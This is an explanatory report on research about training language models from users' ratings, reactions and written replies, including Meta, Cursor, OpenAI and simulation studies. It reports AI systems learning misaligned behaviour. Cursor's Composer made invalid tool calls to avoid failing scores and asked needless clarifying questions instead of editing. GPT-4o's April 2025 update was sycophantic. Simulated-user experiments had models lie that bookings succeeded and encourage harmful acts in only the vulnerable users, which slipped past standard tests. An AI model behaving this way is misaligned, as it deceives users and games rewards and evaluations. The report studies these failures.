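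The argument explains why models are rewarded for guessing, but it doesn't measure how many of today's made-up answers come from test scoring. Human preferences can create a similar incentive, since the raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* penalised refusals more than factual errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models can too, because rewarding length and confidence would push the language model towards detailed fabrications.

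Kalai and colleagues accept that RLHF and DPO have reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. They are more cautious about teaching models new facts, and cite research in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar information at first reduced made-up answers and later increased them.

### Which kinds of accuracy change

The mixed results make sense if feedback works best when the model can already produce the right answer and the rater can recognise it. Both conditions hold when a model has to stay faithful to a supplied text, and InstructGPT improved substantially at this. They often hold when a model has to avoid repeating common misconceptions too, although the gains there were less consistent. Exam performance depends much more on what a model learned in pretraining, and RLHF left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged.

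When raters can't recognise the right answer, their approval can rise while correctness stays flat, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. After preference training, GPT-4 was less well calibrated, and InstructGPT was somewhat worse at translation and at reading tasks that involve numbers. But rewarding models for correctness or calibrated confidence has improved those qualities.

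## Do users' ratings and reactions improve a model in service?

A company with a popular chatbot can test feedback training on its users. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns them to an old or a new version of the model and compares how they behave. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the company can only compare what it records, which is usually ratings, reactions and use, and rarely whether the answers were right.

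### Turning a heart into a reward

Users of the Meta AI assistant can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with continued use. New users who hearted a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The odds were 5% higher for a similar increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for a similar increase in thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who already enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

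Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a classifier that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time and teach the policy nothing. Han and colleagues therefore assembled a million examples in which 10% of the replies had hearts. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to estimate P, the probability of a heart, from the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. The loss for each example is

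−log P if the reply got a heart, and −log(1 − P) if it did not

When the classifier predicts a 0.2 probability that a reply will get a heart, the reply adds 0.22 to the loss if it gets none and 1.61 if it gets one. The trained classifier then serves as a reward model. When it compares two later replies, only one of which got a heart, it scores that one higher about 85% of the time.

A user's heart reaction rates a single reply, whereas a contractor compares two replies to the same prompt. To see how much this difference matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, deleted one answer from each pair and labelled the other as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs. But paid raters had judged every answer in that set, while most users give no reaction.

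A missing heart reaction is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether a user likes an answer from whether the user reacts to it, and assumes a positive reaction appears only when both are true. It therefore treats a missing reaction as ambiguous, whereas Meta's classifier counted it as a zero.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of users like the assistant's factual answers, but only one satisfied user in 2,000 adds a heart. Only 60% like its comforting replies, but one satisfied user in 200 adds a heart. Comforting replies then get hearts 0.3% of the time and factual answers 0.045%, so the classifier learns to score comforting replies nearly seven times as high, even though fewer users like them. Real hearts also clustered in certain kinds of conversation, namely bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

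### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues combined the heart score with two reward models trained on paid annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and trained three versions with hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. For each prompt, the policy wrote four replies, and the highest-scoring one guided the update. Training also included a KL penalty.

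They then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version:

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

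Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% confidence interval is just under 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. The real intervals are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but reward model scores have no natural zero, so percentages of them mean little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts to the one with the highest weight about 56% of the time. The loss of helpfulness was therefore modest, and users gave the version with the highest weight more hearts.

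The extra hearts came mostly from a change of tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The model also learned to say goodbye, because users often add a heart as they finish a conversation, making replies containing "bye" twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The version that gave hearts more weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it said goodbye repeatedly when one user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that an unwanted goodbye would earn no extra reward.

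None of this shows that the answers became more accurate. Some hearts were on factual answers that seemed correct, but the classifier was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues thought the classifier was probably useful only for tone and style.

The model was much better at predicting how users would react. Han and colleagues had it score ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly on hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. A company can use such a model to spot an update that people will dislike before releasing it, as long as the company checks facts and safety separately.

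### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

Meta has published a longer trial on AI characters, which users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight came between then and April 2025.

For each new version, the developers collected conversations with the current model, had annotators judge which replies were more engaging, trained reward models on those judgments, and fine-tuned the new model. After launch, they tested each new version for seven days, typically giving it to 10% of users and comparing them with another 10% who kept the old one.

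The tests measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Seven of the eight versions released after launch did better than the one before. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%.

Depth can mislead on its own because it leaves out people who stop using the product. If half of the active users send two messages a week and the other half send ten, the average is six. If a new version drives away the users who send two, the average rises to ten even though nobody sends more. This explanation is less likely if breadth also rises.

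These gains don't show how much users' reactions contributed, since Meta changed several things between versions. Letting users ask for pictures, for example, raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. In a narrower test that isolated the value of recent conversations, Nie and colleagues trained the same model with reinforcement learning on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. The recent prompts, which showed what users were talking about without requiring them to rate anything, led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the older ones.

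Conversations also exposed faults that the developers could fix. The model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. Developers collected examples of the failure and extra comparisons to correct it. On a set of difficult cases, wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5%. This improvement in quality came from people diagnosing the problem and writing data to address it.

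The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Testers mildly challenged the characters in these conversations, and a language model judged which replies were violations. Most of the improvement came before the launch, since version 7 had already reached 7.5%. Nie and colleagues credit their annotators, who marked violations and rewrote replies. On a broader set of conversations, the share fell from about 27% in version 1 to 16% in version 15.

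### What engagement training cost in accuracy

Before launch, people compared the character model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Yet version 7 scored below the model Meta had built it from on every standard test that Nie and colleagues report. Five of these tests are shown here, with a much smaller Llama model for comparison:

| Test | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 70 billion (starting model) | Character model, version 7, 70 billion |
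|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.4% | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 32.8% | 46.7% | 39.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.5% | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 51.9% | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 71.7% | 86.0% | 66.6% |

The character model did worse on competition mathematics and short programs than a Llama model with about a ninth as many parameters, but it kept most of its advantage on exam questions and school mathematics. Meta had mixed data from Llama's fine-tuning into the training to protect these skills, but accepted some losses because it was making a product for conversation.

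Live users' reactions did not cause these losses, because version 7 came before the launch and the public had used the models only in small tests of versions 2, 3 and 4. Most scores held steady or improved between versions 2 and 7, so repeated rounds of training for engagement did not steadily lower them. The initial change from a general assistant to a social character probably caused more of the losses.

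### Why Meta kept reactions out of the main reward

Version 12 failed, with breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9%. Yet on users' conversations, Meta's reward model had scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than for any successful release. On conversations with internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into kinds of replies that the reward model could not judge reliably, a case of overoptimization. Emoji use had also jumped. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and aim for a win rate of about 60%, and no higher than 65%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again.

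The developers had also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether a user would reply within ten minutes. They found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, mainly because the predictions reflected when people react more than what they like.

Users often gave a thumbs-up to an answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over useful questions. Many reactions came at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Positive reactions were also more frequent in some activities, such as romantic role-play, so a model could predict them from the activity rather than from the quality of the reply. A user who was already happy with the conversation might also react well to a mediocre reply.

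Meta therefore relied less on users' reactions. To choose replies for fine-tuning, its developers ranked the candidates mainly by annotators' preferences, with extra scores for how likely a user was predicted to give a thumbs-up and to send another message. This limits the damage from a flawed signal, which can only affect the choice among replies that existing models write. Even so, another message is an ambiguous sign of success, since users often write back to get a better answer.

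The two Meta projects both found that reactions rewarded pleasant endings, but they reached different conclusions about how to use them. Han and colleagues kept a small weight on hearts during reinforcement learning and thought the version with a weight of 0.1 struck a reasonable balance. Nie and colleagues removed such signals from reinforcement learning.

### Coding tools

Programmers have a better basis for judging a model's work because they usually know what they want the code to do and can run it. Cursor, a code editor, has used programmers' reactions to train two models.

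The first, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how acceptances become rewards. Suppose Tab should offer a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

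0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. Dividing the rewards by 0.75 turns them into 1 for an acceptance and −1/3 for a rejection. These are the points that Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule gives at a confidence threshold of 0.25. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and also takes account of the length of the suggestion.

The training needs users' reactions to suggestions from the current model, because the formula for improving a model assumes that the same model produced the examples. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions and trains on them in a loop that takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

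The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions would therefore have been almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was that unwanted suggestions interrupted programmers less often.

Cursor's second model, Composer, carries out longer tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies arrived 10.3% sooner.

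These are small gains on an already capable model, and Cursor gives no margins of error for them. They are still closer to a measure of correctness than hearts are, because people tend to remove code that doesn't work, but an edit can survive with a bug or security flaw that nobody has noticed. Simulated programming tasks remain the main way to train such models. Live reactions help most with the person giving the instructions, who is hard to simulate.

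Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts didn't lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. Composer also learned to ask needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no points for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

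Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch because real users complain when the work isn't done, but this only helps when users can tell that it isn't done.

### When users can't see the result

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used simulated users and small language models to test how much this matters. The models attempted 30 tasks a day. A separate model judged from the user's reaction whether each attempt had succeeded, and each night the models trained on those judged successful.

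In the shopping tasks, the simulated user knew whether the model had bought the right item. For two weeks, four of the five runs with the best of three judges stayed close to runs trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 this judge no longer had an advantage over letting the model judge itself. In customer service tasks, the simulated customer saw only the conversation, not the database that showed whether the agent had done the job. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it chose for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

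Interpreting reactions better can't solve this problem, because the customer's thanks contained no information about the result. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the model's final performance tended to be worse when more of its training examples were failures (a correlation of −0.81).

People are often in the same position as this customer when they ask a chatbot about medicine or for advice whose consequences will take months to appear.

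### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

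In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

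An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds a reward that favours the flattering answer by 0.4. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 with any one change, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and reinforcement learning makes flattering answers more likely.

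OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish its reward weights or the results of training with and without the thumbs data. The ratings probably contributed, since users, like contractors, sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it's unclear from this episode how much.

The episode is stronger evidence about testing. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it, and its scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive figures and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. An A/B test that measures approval isn't an independent check on a model trained for approval, because both the test and the training can miss faults that users approve of.

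OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It kept using users' ratings, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

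The company also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which could help if people come to regret advice they liked at first. But continued use isn't a safe substitute for measuring satisfaction. At Meta, heart reactions were correlated with higher retention, yet training a model to earn them still made it cheerful and prone to saying goodbye too early.

### Targeting the users who are easiest to please

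Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom would approve of harmful answers. They started mainly from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all the situations they tried.

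Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. It doesn't need pairs of answers to compare, so it suits the ratings that products collect. After each round, they ran the updated model with more simulated users and trained it on the users' ratings.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users asked for support in harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with extreme views.

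At first, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by limiting such users to a small minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly. It did so even when they were not explicitly described as gullible.

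This pattern follows from the reward. Most users would disapprove of harmful encouragement, so the model earns a higher total by using it only on the people who reward it. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of missing that 2% of users entirely.

Existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, even when all the simulated users were exploitable. With 2% exploitable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. The tests didn't contain the cues that set off the learned behaviour.

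Williams and colleagues were only partly successful in preventing the harmful behaviour. They mixed in publicly available safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, but this reduced the behaviour only slightly. It also improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model learned to discourage the user from booking in subtler ways instead of lying that bookings had succeeded.

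These experiments show what training for approval can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. Language models played the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. In one setting, simulated users had a good experience after taking a harmful action, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. But a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

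Training on users' feedback can teach a model to exploit an individual user's weaknesses, a risk that contractors' feedback mostly avoids. A model usually has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that contractors share. A user's messages reveal who the user is, and a chatbot with memory may have much more to draw on. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

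## Can a model learn from what users write back?

Unlike a heart or a thumbs-down, a user's written response can show what was wrong with a reply. If someone asks for three sources and gets two, "you left one out" identifies the fault and implies the correction. Such messages are common in logged conversations, but they don't include a score or a better answer to train on. Two recent methods get around this by using the model's ability to improve an answer after someone points out a problem.

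### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues ask a model to revise its answer in response to a user's complaint, then use DPO to train it to prefer the revised answer to the original. The training prompt leaves out the complaint, so the model learns to give the improved answer the first time.

They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using real conversations from WildChat. ChatGPT had written the answers in those conversations, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama reconstruct the answers from the context. Some complaints may therefore not quite fit the answers they were paired with.

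OpenAI's o3 then compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's originals in conversations held back from training. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after. But Jin and colleagues also trained a version on rewrites that Llama produced without seeing the complaint or its earlier answer, and that version won 46.3%. About 70% of the gain therefore didn't depend on what users had written. On two general tests of chat quality, the complaints added only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

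The method also needs heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that looked low-quality. This filtering raised the reported gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on users' conversations and from 3.3 to 17.7 on the general tests. The model probably learned, in part, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Variety also helped, since conversations from 1,268 users produced a better model than a similar amount of data from ten.

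Their experiment on mathematics is more informative about accuracy. They found no public collection of real users discussing hard reasoning problems, so they simulated the users. They took 10,000 faulty solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed to the first bad step, with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but didn't correct it. The model then rewrote the solution and learned to prefer the new version.

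| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| University-level science and mathematics (Minerva) | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 26.3% | 33.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| Average | 26.5% | 31.8% |

The training conversations contained only mathematics, so the improvement on science questions suggests that the model learned better reasoning habits rather than new facts. The gain in accuracy is real, but the simulated users had help from careful annotators who had already found the faulty step, which someone asking a chatbot about an olympiad problem usually can't do. The experiment also didn't include a version in which the model rewrote the same solutions without the hint, so it's unclear how much of the 5.3 points came from the users' remarks and how much from extra practice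 at mathematics.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the user's reply

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) does not use the rewrite. In one of its examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

The model then processes its own answer twice without writing anything new. In one pass, it calculates the probability of each token given the user's request. In the other, the prompt also contains the complaint, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. Each token's advantage is

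log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

In an invented example, the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.05. "YES" then has an advantage of 0.12, and the comma has an advantage of −2.48. Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, so the model will more often stop after one word. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the part that was right.

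Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation, because it trains the model to respond without the complaint as it would after seeing it. The method needs no reward model, and follow-up messages that change the subject have little effect on training. When a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages of the email's tokens were close to zero, but informal words such as "Hey" had large negative advantages when a user asked for a more formal version.

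They trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. These are the results for two of the models, along with a run on 14,000 conversations picked at random:

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference of an automated judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| Instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
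| Hard mathematics and coding prompts (Arena-Hard) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The clearest gains are in preference and in following instructions, and even these are often small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the larger model's gain of 1.1 points is about six prompts. The same model's gain of 0.8 points on exam questions disappeared when it was trained on random conversations, and the smaller model got worse at hard prompts. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after. The models seem to have learned very little about facts from conversations like these.

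The users' messages did make a difference, though, because the gains can't have come from copying the answers in these conversations, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score to 51.2.

Self-distillation also adapts a model quickly to one person's style. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, an automated judge preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time. The judge was instructed to ignore factual correctness.

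### Is the feedback too noisy?

Before either of these methods appeared, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) argued in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users' replies are a poor basis for training. They labelled every user message in 109 conversations and used a language model to study many more. They found that users of a site for testing chatbots often praised a model for complying with a harmful request, and training on that praise would reinforce the compliance.

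Feedback is also hard to find automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model answer requests that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint included and once from scratch. A reward model scored the answer informed by the complaint higher in only 19% of comparisons. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, still no better than answering from scratch. Training on the informed answers improved results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests.

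Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scoring instead. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user and not just the inactive ones. They also collected 1,000 real complaints. Two models then revised the faulty answers with and without the feedback:

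| Feedback | Model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| On planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| From real users | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| From real users | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Qwen3-8B fixed more errors when the feedback was more detailed. On a smaller set of planted errors, it fixed 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. A written correction can therefore be much more useful than a thumbs-down.

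Don-Yehiya and colleagues next looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better, without showing it the complaint. For real complaints, it chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. The judge seemed to favour improvements in style. Models were also less accurate when judging errors they couldn't have fixed without help, so automatic scoring may miss the value of feedback where it is most needed.

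This is a good explanation for the 19% in the earlier study, where the reward model couldn't see the complaint either. But the reply only tests whether a model can repair an answer after a hint, and a model that can do this won't necessarily give the next user a better answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over but didn't train a model to find out.

The figures for real complaints are less certain than those for planted errors. An automated judge decided whether each revision did what the user asked, and users can ask for the wrong thing. Human ratings matched the judge's only weakly for real complaints (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The feedback on planted errors was also unusually reliable, because the model that planted each error wrote the feedback on it.

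To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train one model with users' complaints and another without them, then test both on questions with known answers. Neither side did this, though Jin and colleagues came close. They compared models trained with and without complaints, but used automated judges to score them, and they did not include the model trained without complaints in their tests with known answers.

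### Sorting feedback before training on it

Part of the noise comes from treating every complaint as a reason to change the model for everyone. A request to make one email more formal doesn't show that all emails should be formal. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each message into separate points and checks, for each point, whether an answer must meet it to fully satisfy the original request.

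A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour, but a request for a cooking analogy doesn't, because an answer can be good without one. Li and colleagues use such optional requests to train a separate component that reads each new answer and determines whether to suggest a similar change. They discard anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points in real conversations as ones that should change the default, 43% as optional and 38% as ones to discard.

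Li and colleagues compared selective training with self-distillation from the whole message, using simulated users and a test called MemoryBench. Qwen3-8B's average score was 49.2 before training, 49.6 after self-distillation and 55.9 after selective training. For Ministral3-14B, the scores were 49.8, 48.7 and 53.2. The results suggest that sorting helps, although Li and colleagues ran self-distillation themselves, and its designers might have got better scores with it.

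Training on real conversations helped less than training on simulated ones. Selective training on real conversations raised Ministral3-14B's score for following instructions by 3.8 points and its win rate on AlpacaEval by 2.5 points, but left its accuracy on 12,032 exam questions practically unchanged (−0.1 points). Lower-quality feedback may be one reason, since Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much developers would gain from real ones.

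### Learning from the code that programmers keep

Users also write back by correcting the model's work directly. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such corrections to train a code-completion tool at the Chinese company Tencent. When a programmer pauses, the tool suggests code to insert at the cursor. Echo records the text on either side of the cursor and waits until the programmer moves elsewhere or changes that text. It then treats the code the programmer has left between the two sides as the answer the tool should have suggested. A language model trims this code to a short, readable unit, and further checks remove faulty or insecure examples. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the tool to produce the code in the remaining examples.

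The share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among outside users, the acceptance rate was 25.0% for the model trained on ordinary data and 37.6% for the one trained with Echo. These are large gains for a product in use. However, the team kept changing how it selected and prepared the data during that time, so the gains come from that work as well as from the programmers' corrections.

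These results also measure acceptance, not correctness. The share of Tencent Cloud developers' code that came from the tool rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. One likely reason is that the tool, like Cursor's Tab, also learned when to suggest nothing. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer keeps may be a quick workaround. Still, unlike someone chatting about history, a programmer who has to make a program run has a strong reason to fix the tool's mistakes.

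### When polite thanks pass for success

Kongsilp's simulations of nightly training, 127 runs lasting up to a year, show that this kind of learning can go badly when nobody checks the results. When the judge that chose the training examples had access to the true outcomes, the average score on shopping tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. Most of this gain came from learning to complete a purchase at all. The models bought something in 19% of the test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks, but the items matched the requests no better than before.

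Models that judged their own work improved for a few days and then declined. In the year-long runs, where they also received the user's reaction, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

When one version of the judge read only the users' reactions, three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. In one attempt, a shopper asked for loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper gave up with the words "thank you so much for trying to help me". The judge accepted this attempt and gave it the top score. After training on one to three such attempts, the models almost stopped buying things.

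A later version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook polite complaints and users giving up for success 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. One run in five still collapsed after a single mistake. A few errors can cause a collapse because early training examples are scarce. Of 20 runs that learned from users' reactions, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less.

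In the customer service tasks, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures that the customers couldn't see. After training on the accepted attempts, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%. Even models trained only on true successes got worse overall, with the larger one falling from 23% to 13%. This was apparently because most of those successes were airline tasks and the models lost other skills. All these models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more robust.

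### Users can teach only what they can observe

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why a better judge couldn't rescue the customer service runs. After a user's message, the odds that the model's work was right are

odds before the message × (probability of the message if the work was right / probability of the message if it was wrong)

If the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, both probabilities are the same, so the ratio is 1 and the message doesn't change the odds, however well a model interprets it.

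In Kongsilp's trial before any training, the judge found clear approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. If one attempt in five succeeds, approval raises the chance of success from 20% to about 68%. In the airline tasks, approval was evidence of failure. The judge found it after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so it lowers the same 20% chance to about 5%. One likely reason is that the right response to some airline customers was to refuse their request.

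Self-distillation also cannot distinguish a true answer from a false one if the user would write the same thing after either. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if a model followed Bayes' rule exactly, an answer's total advantage would depend on how much more likely the user's message was after that answer than in general.

In these studies, the most useful feedback came from people or models that could identify the fault. The user who wanted one word could see the extra ones, and Tencent's programmers could run their code. The simulated mathematics users could use annotators' marks, and the model that described the planted errors had inserted them itself. In ordinary conversations, users can usually observe tone, length, format and whether the model followed an instruction, and these qualities improved most. Users can recognize a factual error only if they already know the fact or can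 check it.

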